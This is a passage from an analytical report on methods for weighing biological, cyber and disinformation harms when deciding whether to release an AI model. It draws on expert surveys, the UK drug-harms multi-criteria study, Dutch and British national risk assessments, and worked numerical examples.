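The researchers point out that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both "weapons & cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". If a company had rushed the system's release to beat a rival and regulators had failed to act, the same case could also count under "competitive dynamics" and "governance failure".

Two experts disagreed about whether to rate an underlying cause by the harms it leads to. One gave governance failure a 40 percent chance of catastrophe because it causes other harms, such as the unsafe release of dangerous systems. Another gave a lack of transparency a low chance of harm because its effects belonged under the risks that follow from it. If the other panellists were similarly divided, the ratings for these underlying causes partly reflect which risk each panellist counted the harm under.

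Overlap between risks makes totals meaningless, though it does not by itself distort the rating of a single risk. If 18 risks each had an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent. If they all described the same few disasters, it could be close to 21.5 percent, the highest figure for any single risk. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warned against combining the probabilities into one overall figure.

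The ranking of concerns also depends partly on how the researchers divided the risks. Of the experts, 22.1 percent chose disinformation and influence, and 21.6 percent chose loss of consensus reality. If none chose both, a single category for the two would have reached 43.7 percent, far above the 26.8 percent for weapons and cyberattacks. Separate categories for biology and cyber would probably each have scored below 26.8 percent.

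### Using the results to set a threshold

The panel rated the combined effect of all AI systems worldwide over five years. The ratings don't show how much a single model would add to that effect, which a company needs to know when deciding whether to release the model. They also don't distinguish between release conditions.

The survey also did not specify a baseline for measuring harm. One panellist asked whether experts should rate the total harm or the difference from a world without AI. Another observed that if 200 graphic designers earning $50,000 each lost a year's work to AI, the loss would count as substantial harm even if society as a whole gained.

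The two scenarios are of limited help in choosing safeguards. The researchers described pragmatic mitigations only briefly and accept that experts imagined different policies. The drop from 21 to 12 percent for weapons and cyberattacks suggests that the panel thought ordinary measures could prevent many disasters, but it doesn't show whether the experts had in mind chatbot filters, DNA screening or better network security. The answers also date from 2025, before the cyber results for Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra.

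The results are more useful for deciding which harms a company should consider at all. Experts gave every risk, including all three kinds of disinformation, more than a 5 percent chance of catastrophe even with mitigations. This is a reason not to leave disinformation out of a release decision just because nobody can put a figure on its harm. The results don't show that a persuasion test would help, because the only one of the three kinds in the top five, false information, concerns errors that AI systems make or spread inadvertently.

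A company could adapt the method by describing one model, one kind of attack and one release condition, then asking experts for the probability of each severity level with and without the release. If, for example, they put the chance of a catastrophic biological attack at 2.0 percent without the release and 2.3 percent with it, the marginal risk would be 0.3 percentage points. The company would need separate panels for biology and cyber, a severity scale without gaps, and a clear statement of whether losses add up over time. To compare the answers across domains, it would also have to decide how much worse each level is than the one below.

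## Multi-criteria analysis with expert weights in the British study of drug harms

Multi-criteria analysis scores options on several criteria and combines the scores using explicit weights. In *Drug harms in the UK* (The Lancet, 2010), David Nutt, Leslie King and Lawrence Phillips used it to compare harms as different as overdose deaths, crime and family breakdown. They ranked 20 drugs by overall harm and put alcohol above heroin. A panel on AI could weigh biological, cyber and political harm the same way, although critics of the drug study doubt that a single harm score should decide what is legal.

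### How the panel scored 20 drugs

The panel consisted of members of the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, including two invited specialists, and met for one day. Nine of its 16 criteria covered harm to users, such as death, dependence and the loss of relationships. The other seven covered harm to others, such as injury, crime and economic cost.

On each criterion, the most harmful drug scored 100 and a harmless one would have scored zero. A score of 50 was meant to represent half as much harm of that kind as the worst drug did.

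The panel could not simply add these scores, because the worst drug for environmental damage may do far less harm than the worst drug for crime, yet each scores 100. It therefore used swing weighting, in which people compare the step from 0 to 100 on one criterion with the same step on another. The criterion with the most important step receives a weight of 100. If the panel considers another step half as important, that criterion receives 50. Analysts then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and calculate each drug's total:

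Total harm = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₆s₁₆

Here s is the drug's score on a criterion and w is the criterion's weight. Harm to users received 46 percent of the total weight and harm to others 54 percent, according to *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, in which the drug-policy researchers Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011) critique the study.

| Drug | Total harm | Points from harm to users | Points from harm to others | Share from harm to others |
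|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 72 | 26 | 46 | 64% |
| Heroin | 55 | 34 | 21 | 38% |
| Crack cocaine | 54 | 37 | 17 | 31% |
| Tobacco | 26 | 17 | 9 | 35% |

Alcohol came first because of the harm it does to people other than the drinker. Based on the published figures, crack cocaine would overtake alcohol if the weight on harm to others fell from 54 percent to below about 31 percent. Alcohol would therefore stay first despite quite large disagreements about values, though the order of cocaine and tobacco, which scored 27 and 26, probably would not hold.

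Few methods make it so easy to test whether changing the weights changes the ranking. The British government's guide for its analysts, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), treats this test as essential. In the guide's example, one option leads another by 85 points to 78.5. When the panel raises the weight of one criterion from 50 to 60 percent and lowers the weights of two others, the second option leads by 83 to 82.5.

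### Conditions for a valid weighted sum

Phillips also helped write the British government's manual on the method, *Multi-criteria analysis* (Dodgson, Spackman and colleagues, 2009), which explains when analysts may add weighted scores together.

The criteria must not count the same harm twice, because that would give it more weight than it deserves. The manual's test is to imagine a drug company that could develop either of two compounds. Both would cost and earn the same, but one meets a greater medical need. If the company prefers that one, medical need matters to it for some reason other than profit, and both criteria can stay. The same test works for AI. Suppose two models would cause equal losses from fraud, one by breaking into accounts and the other by deceiving the victims. If an assessor considers them equally bad, fraud should count under cyber harm and not again under disinformation.

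The criteria must also be independent, meaning that a panel can score an option on one criterion without knowing its scores on the others. Caulkins and colleagues argue that the drug study doesn't meet this condition. A substance that causes dependence but no other harm would be no more worrying than water, and a deadly poison that nobody wants to take, like arsenic, is not much of a drug problem either. A substance that people keep taking although it damages them is a serious problem. A weighted sum can't represent this, because a given level of dependence adds the same number of points however harmful the drug is otherwise.

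An AI scheme could easily have this fault if it scored abilities instead of harms. Suppose one criterion measures a model's help with planning a biological attack and another its help with laboratory work. With equal weights, a model that scores 100 and 0 gets the same total as one that scores 50 and 50, even though an attacker needs to succeed at both stages. Dodgson and colleagues recommend merging such criteria into one. Here, the panel could score the total biological harm it expects from each model, which would reflect how the abilities combine.

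Finally, the weights have to depend on the range of each scale. The 2024 guide says analysts must not set them by importance alone, and gives the example of a family choosing a car. Safety is very important to the family, but if all the cars on its list are about equally safe, safety should have a low weight. A panel therefore cannot set a weight just by judging that biological harm matters more than political harm. It also has to know how much of each it is comparing.

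Published weights are easy to misread because they compare the full range of each scale, from no harm to the harm done by the worst drug. The drug panel gave deaths caused directly by a drug, such as overdoses, 80 percent of the weight of deaths linked to it in other ways, such as road accidents. The worst drug for direct deaths may kill fewer people than the worst drug for indirect ones, so the lower weight does not mean the panel valued an overdose victim's life at 80 percent of anyone else's.

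A new option can also change the range. If a new drug caused twice as many overdose deaths as the current worst one, it would score 100, every other drug's score on that criterion would halve, and the panel would have to double the criterion's weight to keep its judgement the same. AI companies would face this problem repeatedly, since they assess models one at a time and each may be more capable than the last. Dodgson and colleagues suggest fixed scales for options that arrive one after another, with 100 defined as the most extreme feasible result. For AI, that could be the worst plausible harm of each kind.

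### A swing question for AI harms

On such scales, a panel would have to judge whether the step from no added risk to the worst plausible biological harm matters more than the same step for political harm, and by how much. The members can't do this consistently until someone describes both worst cases. The table uses invented descriptions and weights.

| Harm from one model | Score of 0 | Score of 100 | Weight |
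|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | No added risk | An added 1 percent chance each year of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people | 100 |
| Cyber | No added losses | $100 billion in added losses a year | 40 |
| Political | No added deception | Deception that changes the winner of one national election a year | 20 |

This panel considers the biological step five times as bad as the political one. Suppose it then gives a model 10 for biological harm, 60 for cyber and 80 for political harm. The total is

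0.10 × 100 + 0.60 × 40 + 0.80 × 20 = 10 + 24 + 16 = 50

The model's political harm counts for more than its biological harm, despite having a much lower weight, because the model is much closer to the political worst case than to the biological one.

The weights also imply an exchange rate between deaths and money. A 1 percent annual chance of 100,000 deaths is 1,000 expected deaths a year. The panel gave this biological step a weight of 100 and the $100 billion cyber loss a weight of 40, so it treated $100 billion as equal to 400 expected deaths, or $250 million per death. That is about 18 times the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million. At the department's value, the 1,000 deaths would equal $14.2 billion, and the cyber step should have seven times the weight of the biological one instead of less than half.

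Members who see this result can revise their weights or defend them, for instance by arguing that an epidemic does lasting damage that a count of deaths leaves out. Either response is better than leaving the rate hidden. The same arithmetic makes the stolen election equivalent to 200 expected deaths or $50 billion, which some members might find absurd. Multi-criteria analysis can include disinformation without an agreed unit because people can judge how bad an outcome is without measuring it. But the panel still needs evidence for giving the model 80 for political harm instead of 20.

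The panel needs good descriptions of the steps it is comparing, because the right weights depend on the size of those steps. If the biological worst case involved 10 million deaths instead of 100,000, the step would be 100 times as large in expected deaths. The model's score would fall from 10 to 0.1, and the biological weight would have to rise from 100 to 10,000 to keep the total at 50. A panel that thinks mainly about which subject is more important could give the same five-to-one answer as before, which would make biological risk count for a hundredth as much.

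Probability is a further difficulty because scores of this kind measure how much people care about an outcome. Dodgson and colleagues point out that analysts have to handle differences in likelihood separately. A panel could compare an epidemic with a stolen election as if both had happened, and analysts could then multiply each score by the event's probability. That treats a 1 percent chance of a disaster as one hundredth as bad as the disaster. Analysts could instead ask members to choose between gambles, which would show whether they want to give rare catastrophes extra weight. But many people find such questions confusing, and probabilities as small as those of biological disasters would make them harder still.

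### Why a harm score cannot settle legal control

Caulkins and colleagues accept that scientific evidence should inform drug policy, but they argue that even a perfect ranking of harm would not show which drugs to ban. Policymakers have to compare the consequences of banning a drug with those of allowing it, and its current harm is only part of that comparison. Alcohol ranked as the most harmful drug in the study, but someone who accepts that result can still oppose a ban, because Prohibition in the United States led to large-scale gang violence. Some harms, such as the cost of police and prisons, come partly from the law. The ranking also leaves out the pleasure people get from alcohol, which is a large part of why it is legal.

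The same argument applies to AI releases. A company needs to know a model's marginal risk and its benefits, and a harm score doesn't measure either one.

Allowing one drug can also undermine a ban on another. Any limit between 27 and 54 points would prohibit crack and allow powder cocaine, although crack is easy to make from the powder. Similarly, if a company withholds a dangerous model but publishes the weights of a safer one, other people may be able to retrain the safer model to be dangerous. Caulkins and colleagues also note that maintaining a ban on a rarely used drug is much easier than introducing one on a drug that millions already use. This is a reason to judge an AI model before its release, since nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded.

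The critics also found a mistake in how the study combines its scores. The panel mostly measured harm to users per person but harm to others across society. Tobacco and GHB, a sedative also taken as a party drug, therefore both scored 37 out of 100 for harm to users, although Britain had 8.5 million smokers and only about 50,000 GHB users. The total scores were 26 for tobacco and 19 for GHB. Few people would believe that tobacco does only a third more harm to the country than GHB, and Caulkins and colleagues call hiding the number of users in this way "analytical malpractice".

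A panel on AI could make the same mistake if it scored biological harm by how much a model helps one attacker and cyber harm by total losses across millions of victims. Persuasion tests make this mistake more likely because they measure the effect on each person who talks to a model, not how many people a campaign reaches. How a model is released changes the number of users far more than the effect of each use, so a score per user would understate the difference between vetted access and downloadable weights.

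The critics propose replacing the ranking with a harm matrix that has a column for each kind of harm and at least two rows for each drug, one for current law and one for the proposed law. Policymakers would see, for instance, that heroin kills many people by overdose but does little damage to organs, while tobacco kills slowly through cancer and heart disease. An AI company could make a similar matrix with a row for each release condition and columns for expected deaths, financial losses and political effects.

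Some of this criticism is compatible with what Nutt, King and Phillips had written. They noted that their results matched Britain's legal classification of drugs poorly, and that the classification is not based only on harm. The manual that Phillips helped write also explains how a matrix without weights can mislead people. They often add up the entries in their heads, which treats every column as equally important, or reject an option because of one bad entry. They also tend to overemphasise familiar or recent events. Explicit weights still depend on judgement, but other people can see that judgement and object to it.

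The manual's defence is sound, but it justifies weighted scores only as an aid to a decision. British government practice is consistent with that. Under the 2024 guide, analysts first reject any option that fails a minimum standard. They may then use multi-criteria analysis to narrow a long list, but must use cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis to assess the options that remain. A company could similarly reject every release condition that fails a biological threshold, however low the other harms are, and use weights only to compare the rest. A weighted sum alone would let a low cyber score offset a high biological one.

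### Weighting schemes made for AI

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review of the field, reports that companies still have little guidance on how to incorporate AI test results into broader risk models. The closest examples of multi-criteria analysis for AI address narrower questions or omit the weights.

Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026), in *No-Harm-Jury*, come closest to the method. They had one language model answer 3,000 medical exam and research questions. Five models, including the one that wrote the answers, then scored each answer from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm. (They excluded 151 empty answers.) The weights, which add up to 1, are:

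- informational harm, such as false medical claims: 0.25
- social harm, such as stereotyping: 0.20
- psychological harm: 0.15
- harm to the patient's autonomy: 0.15
- economic harm: 0.10
- harm to privacy: 0.10
- epistemic harm, such as promoting pseudoscience: 0.05

The researchers say these weights are their own synthesis, not the result of an empirical study, and recommend a Delphi study with clinicians and medical ethicists to check them. They also did not ask anyone to compare steps between defined outcomes when setting the weights, as swing weighting requires.

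The weights don't affect whether an answer is classed as critical. The system takes the median of the five scores for each kind of harm and classes the answer as critical if any median reaches 0.4, a highest-category rule like OpenAI's in 2023. It reports the weighted total separately. An answer that scores 0.4 for informational harm and zero for everything else is therefore critical, even though its weighted total is only 0.10. One that scores 0.39 for every kind of harm has a total almost four times as high but is not critical.

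Under this rule, between 2.9 and 13.4 percent of answers were critical, depending on the set of questions, and informational harm was the most common reason. The five judge models differed considerably. One scored social harm at about twice the group's average, and another scored informational harm at 0.4 times the average. Using the median limits the influence of any one judge, but it can't correct an error that most of them share.

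*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a scheme in which a developer scores every hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying its likelihood, severity and observability (how hard it is to detect or control). The evaluation gave the developer 0 percent for the precision of its method, partly because it doesn't explain how to arrive at the scores.

Multiplication at least lets likelihood and severity interact, which a weighted sum would not. But if each factor runs from 1 to 4, a frequent and moderate hazard (4 × 2 × 2) and a rare, severe and hidden one (1 × 4 × 4) both score 16. The numbers are ranks, as in the Delphi study's severity score, so the tie has no clear meaning. The scheme also uses one severity score for all kinds of harm, so whoever assigns it has to compare deaths with financial losses or political damage without published weights.

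*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classifies six risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, along seven dimensions. The dimensions are categories, such as whether someone causes the harm on purpose and whether it spreads to people who were not involved. They help a company choose safeguards, since checking customers' identities works against deliberate misuse but not against accidents. They don't show how bad one risk is compared with another. The six risks also don't include disinformation.

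None of these schemes weighs biological, cyber and political harm against one another to decide whether to release a model. A limited search of preprints found no other scheme that does. Some governments score such threats together for national planning, but not for the release of a particular model.

### Who should set the weights

Scientists are the obvious people to score the harms, because how many more cyberattacks a model would cause is a question of fact, even if nobody knows the answer yet. But weighting the harms requires value judgments, such as how many stolen accounts are as bad as one stolen election, and an expert on malware has no special authority to make them. Caulkins and colleagues make this point about the drug study, arguing that the public can't hand the weights over to scientists without asking whether the scientists' values represent those of the electorate.

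Experts can still help set the weights, because people can't judge the difference between two outcomes unless they understand both. A panel member who doesn't know how an epidemic disrupts hospitals may give it too little weight. But specialists may overrate the danger they study, and a panel with five virologists and one political scientist could produce a high biological weight for that reason alone.

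AI companies have the weakest claim to set the weights. They know their models best, but they profit from releases and could choose weights that favour the models they want to sell. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds", because a threshold expresses how much risk society is willing to accept. The same reasoning applies to weights. Regulators can include the public through consultations, as American nuclear regulators did when they developed their safety goals in the 1980s. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also recommends that several groups with a stake in the outcome deliberate on thresholds.

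A legitimate regulator might care about who is harmed as well as the kind of harm. Koessler and colleagues mention that American oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter risk limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, where people are especially vulnerable. A scheme with one weight per kind of harm would count $1 billion stolen from pensioners the same as $1 billion stolen from banks.

Researchers can also use the public's values directly, as they do in estimating the value of a statistical life. For harms without a market, they can run a choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between policies with different results. One policy might prevent $40 billion in cyber losses, and another might prevent the theft of an election. If respondents split evenly between them, the two outcomes should get about the same weight on average. Such experiments can reach thousands of people,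 but most respondents have little time to learn what the outcomes involve, and many struggle with small probabilities.

An average can also hide a deep disagreement. Suppose half the public gives the political step in the earlier example a weight of 0, because it thinks voters are responsible for what they believe, and the other half gives it 40. The average is 20, which nobody supports. The model's total is 50 with the average weight, 34 with the first group's weight and 66 with the second group's. If the limit is 40, the first group would release the model and the second would not.

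Regulators should therefore calculate the total with each group's weights before settling on one set. If every group reaches the same verdict, regulators can decide on that model without resolving the disagreement. If the verdicts differ, as they do here, more data on the model won't settle the matter, and someone accountable to the public has to choose.

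## National risk assessments that score pandemics, cyberattacks and political interference together

The Dutch and British governments each already plot pandemics, cyberattacks and political interference on a single grid. Their analysts write a scenario for each threat and rate its likelihood and impact on five-level scales. The Dutch rate damage to democracy as a separate type of impact, alongside deaths and costs. The British added interference in democratic processes to their public register only in July 2026.

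### The Dutch criteria

In 2007 the Dutch government approved a security strategy that used multi-criteria analysis to classify threats (Pruyt and Wijnmalen, 2010, *National Risk Assessment in The Netherlands*). The National Network of Safety and Security Analysts (ANV) now does the scoring. Its members include the national public health institute, economists, foreign policy researchers and both Dutch intelligence services.

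ANV's *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), the guide to the method, sets out 18 criteria for impact under six national interests.

| National interest | What analysts score |
|---|---|
| Territorial security | Loss of territory, damage to the country's international position, loss of control over digital space, damage to allied territory |
| Physical security | Deaths, serious injuries and chronic illness, lack of basic necessities |
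| Economic security | Costs, damage to the vitality of the economy |
| Ecological security | Lasting damage to nature and the environment |
| Social and political stability | Disruption of daily life, damage to the democratic constitutional state, social impact |
| International order | Damage to norms of sovereignty, human rights treaties, the financial system and multilateral institutions; instability in nearby states |

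A scenario gets a letter from A (limited) to E (catastrophic) on each criterion that applies. It also gets a letter from A to E for likelihood, with separate procedures for deliberate and accidental events.

For loss of territory, which includes biological contamination, analysts read the letter from a table of area and duration.

| Duration | Up to 100 km² | 100–1,000 km² | 1,000–10,000 km² | Over 10,000 km² |
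|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 days | A | A | B | C |
| 1 to 4 weeks | A | B | C | D |
| 1 to 6 months | B | C | D | E |
| Half a year or longer | C | D | E | E |

Assessors then raise the letter by one if the area has more than 1,000 people per square kilometre, and lower it by one if it has fewer than 250. A pathogen that made 150 square kilometres unusable for two months would get a C, or a D in a densely populated area. The table gives the same score to losing 500 square kilometres for three months as to losing 5,000 for two weeks, so even a single criterion requires a judgement about how much area matters relative to duration.

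### Scoring an intrusion and a diplomatic crisis

On the Dutch scale for digital space, ANV scores the unwanted access itself, whatever the intruder does with it, which an estimate of financial losses would miss. The letter score depends mainly on who was attacked. Providers of vital services count most, followed by a middle group that includes central government, digital service providers and universities, and then everyone else. An attack on a small firm such as a local bakery doesn't count unless it could also do enough harm to score on another criterion.

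Analysts raise the letter score if the intruder reached a considerable share of the organisations in a group, and raise it again if the aim was ideological or geopolitical. A foreign state that enters the networks of several power companies and does nothing can therefore score higher on this criterion than a gang that enters the same networks for ransom. The state's intrusion might not appear in a count of dollars lost.

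ANV scores the outages, fear and costs that follow an intrusion under other criteria, which helps to avoid counting the same loss twice. Some overlap remains because coordinated cyberattacks also count as a sign of damage to the country's international position, so a single campaign can raise the letter score for both the intrusion and the international position.

The scale for international position shows how analysts can score political harm that has no natural unit. It consists of ten observable signs in three groups:

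- hostile acts, such as large demonstrations against the Netherlands, threats to embassies and cyberattacks
- damage to political relations, such as the expulsion of diplomats or the cancellation of important visits
- damage to other relations, such as a boycott of Dutch goods or a sharp fall in travel

The letter depends on how many groups are affected and how many signs are present. Suppose a dispute leads to mass demonstrations, cyberattacks and a boycott of Dutch goods. Two groups are affected, with two signs in one and one in the other. That is more than the minimum but less than half of the possible signs, so the scenario gets a C. With only demonstrations and a boycott, it would get a B.

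Two analysts who disagree about Dutch foreign policy could still agree on these letters, because they only have to agree on what would happen. The weakness is that every sign counts the same, so ending diplomatic relations with another country counts no more than cancelling important visits.

Damage to the democratic state has its own scale from A to E, so a scenario about a manipulated election can reach the top of it even if nobody dies and no money is lost. The same scenario would not count under California's SB 53.

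A regulator could draw up a similar list of signs for AI-driven interference, such as a postponed vote, candidates withdrawing after threats, a court annulling a result, or a losing side refusing to accept defeat. Experts could then estimate how likely each sign would be with and without a particular model. They would still have to guess how a model's messages lead to such events.

### Combining the letters

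Analysts need a single impact score to place a scenario on a chart. In the original Dutch approach, they turned the letters into numbers, combined them in a weighted sum like the one in the drug study, and repeated the calculation with other weights to see whether the ranking changed.

An invented example with four of the criteria illustrates such a check. Suppose each letter is worth three times the one before it, so that A to E are worth 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81, and a criterion that doesn't apply is worth 0.

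| Scenario | Deaths | Costs | Daily life | Democratic state | Score with equal weights | Score with 55% on the democratic state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | E | E | E | B | 61.5 | 38.1 |
| Cyberattack on the power grid | B | D | D | A | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| Foreign interference in an election | – | A | A | D | 7.3 | 15.2 |

The pandemic ranks first under either set of weights. Political interference ranks above the cyberattack only when the weight on the democratic state exceeds about 41 percent. A government could therefore put pandemics first without settling its disagreement about values, but it would have to settle it before ranking the other two.

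Equal weights aren't neutral either, because splitting an interest into more criteria can give it more influence without anyone having argued that it matters more. If all 18 Dutch criteria counted equally, the five for international order would together get 28 percent of the weight and the single ecological criterion less than 6 percent. If the six interests counted equally, both would get about 17 percent. Deaths would get less than 6 percent under either scheme, the same as damage to the democratic state.

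### What the Dutch found

The most recent full assessment, ANV's *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), has separate chapters on infectious disease, cyber threats and unwanted interference in the democratic state, followed by one risk diagram for all the themes. In the Dutch government's *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (2026), ministers confirmed that this analysis and the security strategy built on it are still the framework for the whole government.

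The previous assessment, from 2019, offers a rare test of such scores because a pandemic began within months. It had rated an influenza pandemic among the highest risks, with a likely occurrence and a large impact, according to the think tank HCSS. Tim Sweijs, an HCSS researcher who had helped develop the method, said that the analysis had predicted the likelihood and impact of pandemics but not the economic consequences. As one of the method's developers, he is not a neutral judge, and a single pandemic can't show whether "likely" was the right word. But his remark points to a danger in overall scores, which can look right even when the score on one criterion is badly wrong. In this case the criterion was economic harm, which anyone converting the pandemic's harm into money would have relied on.

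ANV revisited the threats in 2024 without repeating the full assessment. Veiligheidsregio Brabant-Noord's *Trendanalyse Nationale Veiligheid 2024*, a summary by a regional safety authority, lists unwanted influence on democracy among the threats that had grown. It reports no major change in cyber threats but warns that this could shift very quickly.

### The British register

The UK's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment. The 2026 edition has 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. Each describes a "reasonable worst case", meaning the worst plausible version of an event after analysts have excluded highly unlikely extremes.

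The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the likelihood bands.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event | Under 0.2% | 0.2–1% | 1–5% | 5–25% | Over 25% |

The UK's National Risk Register gives a future pandemic a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 5, or "catastrophic", in a scenario where up to half the population falls ill. Three new entries, for cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water systems and police systems, have the same likelihood but only a "moderate" impact of 3. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that "moderate" means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

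The two likelihood scores of 4 cover different periods. The government estimates the chance of accidents and natural events over five years, but of malicious acts over two, because malicious threats change faster. A 5 to 25 percent chance is about 1 to 6 percent a year when spread over five years, and about 2.5 to 13 percent a year over two. A cyberattack with the same score as a pandemic is therefore about two and a half times as likely in any given year. The labels can also mislead, because the government's guide calls the 5 to 25 percent band "high" for the pandemic, while Infosecurity Magazine quotes "highly unlikely" for the same band in the cyber entries.

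The new entry on democratic interference covers attacks on election infrastructure, a worsening online information space, intimidation of candidates or voters, leaks of hacked material, and foreign involvement in any of these. The guide gives the pandemic's scores in its text but describes the interference risk without scores. A single score for such a broad entry would be of little use for judging disinformation in particular, since a break-in at an electoral office and the mass circulation of fake videos differ in both likelihood and effect.

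Biological attacks are also listed separately from pandemics, which matters for AI because the risk of a natural pandemic is a poor guide to the risk of misuse. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* reports that an earlier edition rated large attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as catastrophic, a level associated with more than 1,000 deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage.

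These descriptions allow a rough check of the British scale's consistency. The moderate level ends at 200 deaths or "hundreds of millions" of pounds, which is about £5 million per death if that range stops at £1 billion. The catastrophic level begins at 1,000 deaths or "tens of billions", which is £10 million per death if that range starts at £10 billion. The implied value per death only doubles between these two levels, whereas on the Delphi study's scale it fell to a tenth between one level and the next. The British scale also treats 400 casualties like 200 deaths, so an injury counts half as much as a death, while under SB 53 the two count the same.

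### From the average to the worst consequence

The UK government has changed how it combines different kinds of harm. In 2015, its *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* scored five kinds from 0 to 5 and averaged the scores to get the overall impact: deaths, illness and injury, social disruption, economic harm and psychological impact. In 2026, the overall impact is "driven by the most severe consequences" across seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, international order and the environment.

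Scoring a risk by its worst consequence instead of the mean can reverse a ranking. Suppose an interference campaign destroys public confidence, which the 2015 analysts would have scored as a psychological impact of 5, but does no other harm. A regional computer failure scores 2 in every category. The campaign scores 1 and the failure 2 under the mean, but they score 5 and 2 if the worst consequence decides. The old averaging rule gave political harm a very low score unless it also caused deaths, disruption or losses.

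The new wording comes close to OpenAI's highest-category rule, under which lesser harms don't affect the result. In the invented Dutch example, the cyberattack and the election interference would both be rated D overall, although the cyberattack scores D on two criteria and the interference on only one. Revising a single score can also change a scenario's overall rating. In 2026, the UK government raised its rating for the failure of water infrastructure to catastrophic after further analysis showed much worse effects on essential services than it had expected.

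None of the seven British dimensions is named after democracy, so analysts presumably have to score interference by its effects on behaviour, security or international order. That makes the result harder to interpret than a Dutch letter score for damage to the democratic state.

### Vlek's criticism

The psychologist Charles Vlek (2013), in *How Solid Is the Dutch (and the British) National Risk Assessment?*, accepted that the Dutch had worked out their method thoroughly but doubted that the results were scientifically solid. He objected to the method's rigid evaluation of impact on many criteria and to its forced comparison of very different scenarios. He also found that it involved stakeholders too little and lacked clear rules for deciding which risks are acceptable. More broadly, he worried that experts could pre-empt judgements that belong to politicians.

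Pruyt, Wijnmalen and Bökkerink (2013) responded in the same journal with *What Can We Learn from the Evaluation of the Dutch National Risk Assessment?* They had inside knowledge of the assessment they were defending. The Dutch guide *Working with scenarios, risk assessment and capabilities* (2012) names all three and lists Bökkerink under the Ministry of Security and Justice.

Repeating the calculation with different weights answers part of Vlek's criticism, because politicians can see which rankings depend on values and decide those themselves. It doesn't address his point about acceptability, because whatever the weights, a chart can show that a pandemic is worse than a cyberattack but not whether either risk is too high.

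The gap does limited damage to national planning. A government can't forbid a pandemic, so it prepares for one, and much of that preparation is useful however it ranks the risks. The British government says it plans for consequences that many risks share, such as overloaded hospitals or the loss of essential services. If it mistakenly ranks a cyberattack on the water supply above a drought, the water tankers it buys will still help in a drought. Errors matter more in a release decision, where even a small one in the comparison can change a yes into a no.

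### Using national scores for an AI release

The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* describes the register as a planning tool that is "not intended to be a prediction of future events". Like the Delphi panel, the register's analysts rate the total risk, not the increase caused by one AI model.

The likelihood bands are too wide for analysts to measure a model's effect well by scoring each scenario twice, once with the model released and once without it. Suppose a model raises the two-year chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people from 0.3 to 0.9 percent. This adds 600 expected deaths, but the likelihood score stays at 2. If another model raises the chance from 0.95 to 1.05 percent, it adds 100 expected deaths, but the score rises to 3. Analysts would have to compare the underlying percentages and use the bands only to present the results.

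The highest British impact level, like SB 53, doesn't distinguish a disaster with 1,100 deaths from one with a million. Excluding highly unlikely extremes is sensible when deciding how many hospital beds to keep in reserve, but it could leave out the very large epidemics that account for much of Righetti's average death toll.

The British government treats AI itself as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life, and assesses it with a separate method. In February 2026, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) was asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. He replied that the 2025 edition referred to AI as a chronic risk. Officials must now show how chronic risks make sudden events worse. The guide notes, for instance, that AI can automate cyberattacks and make them easier to launch,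 but it doesn't estimate how much of the 5 to 25 percent chance of an attack is due to AI. Such an estimate, broken down by release condition, would be more useful to a company than the present score.

National assessments also leave out most of the people a release could affect. ANV counts an intrusion only if it reaches organisations in the Netherlands or Dutch organisations abroad. If criminals used a model to shut down hospitals in Indonesia, the Dutch score for digital space would not change. Published model weights would be available in both countries, so a developer estimating the total harm would have to combine many national assessments, most of which use different scales.

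## The same two models judged under each method

The choice of rule can decide which of two models a company may release. In the example below, model Y causes almost nine times as much expected harm in dollars as model X, but a limit on large accidents stops only X. Both models are fictional, and every figure in the first table is an assumption about what each model would add in a year if the public could use it through an interface.

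| Assumed input | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of a biological attack that kills 100,000 people | 1 in 10,000 | None |
| Added cyber losses | $0.2 billion, no incident above $1 million | $3 billion, no incident above $50 million |
| Deaths from cyberattacks | None | None |
| Disinformation | Little | Strong capacity to persuade |
| Ratings on OpenAI's 2023 scale | CBRN high, others low | Persuasion high, cyber medium, others low |
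| Scores for biological, cyber and disinformation harm | 80, 20, 10 | 0, 60, 70 |

The rules give these results.

| Rule | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm, with a limit of $1 billion a year | Passes | Fails |
| Single-incident legal test (SB 53) | Catastrophic | Not catastrophic |
| Dutch accident limit | Fails | Passes |
| Highest-category rule (OpenAI, 2023) | Held back | Held back |
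| Separate gates without persuasion (OpenAI, 2025) | Needs biological safeguards | Passes |
| Weighted sum, biological weight 0.3 | 34 | 46 (worse) |
| Weighted sum, biological weight 0.5 | 48 (worse) | 32 |
| Delphi severity score, per incident | 2.0 | 3.0 (worse) |

### Expected harm in dollars

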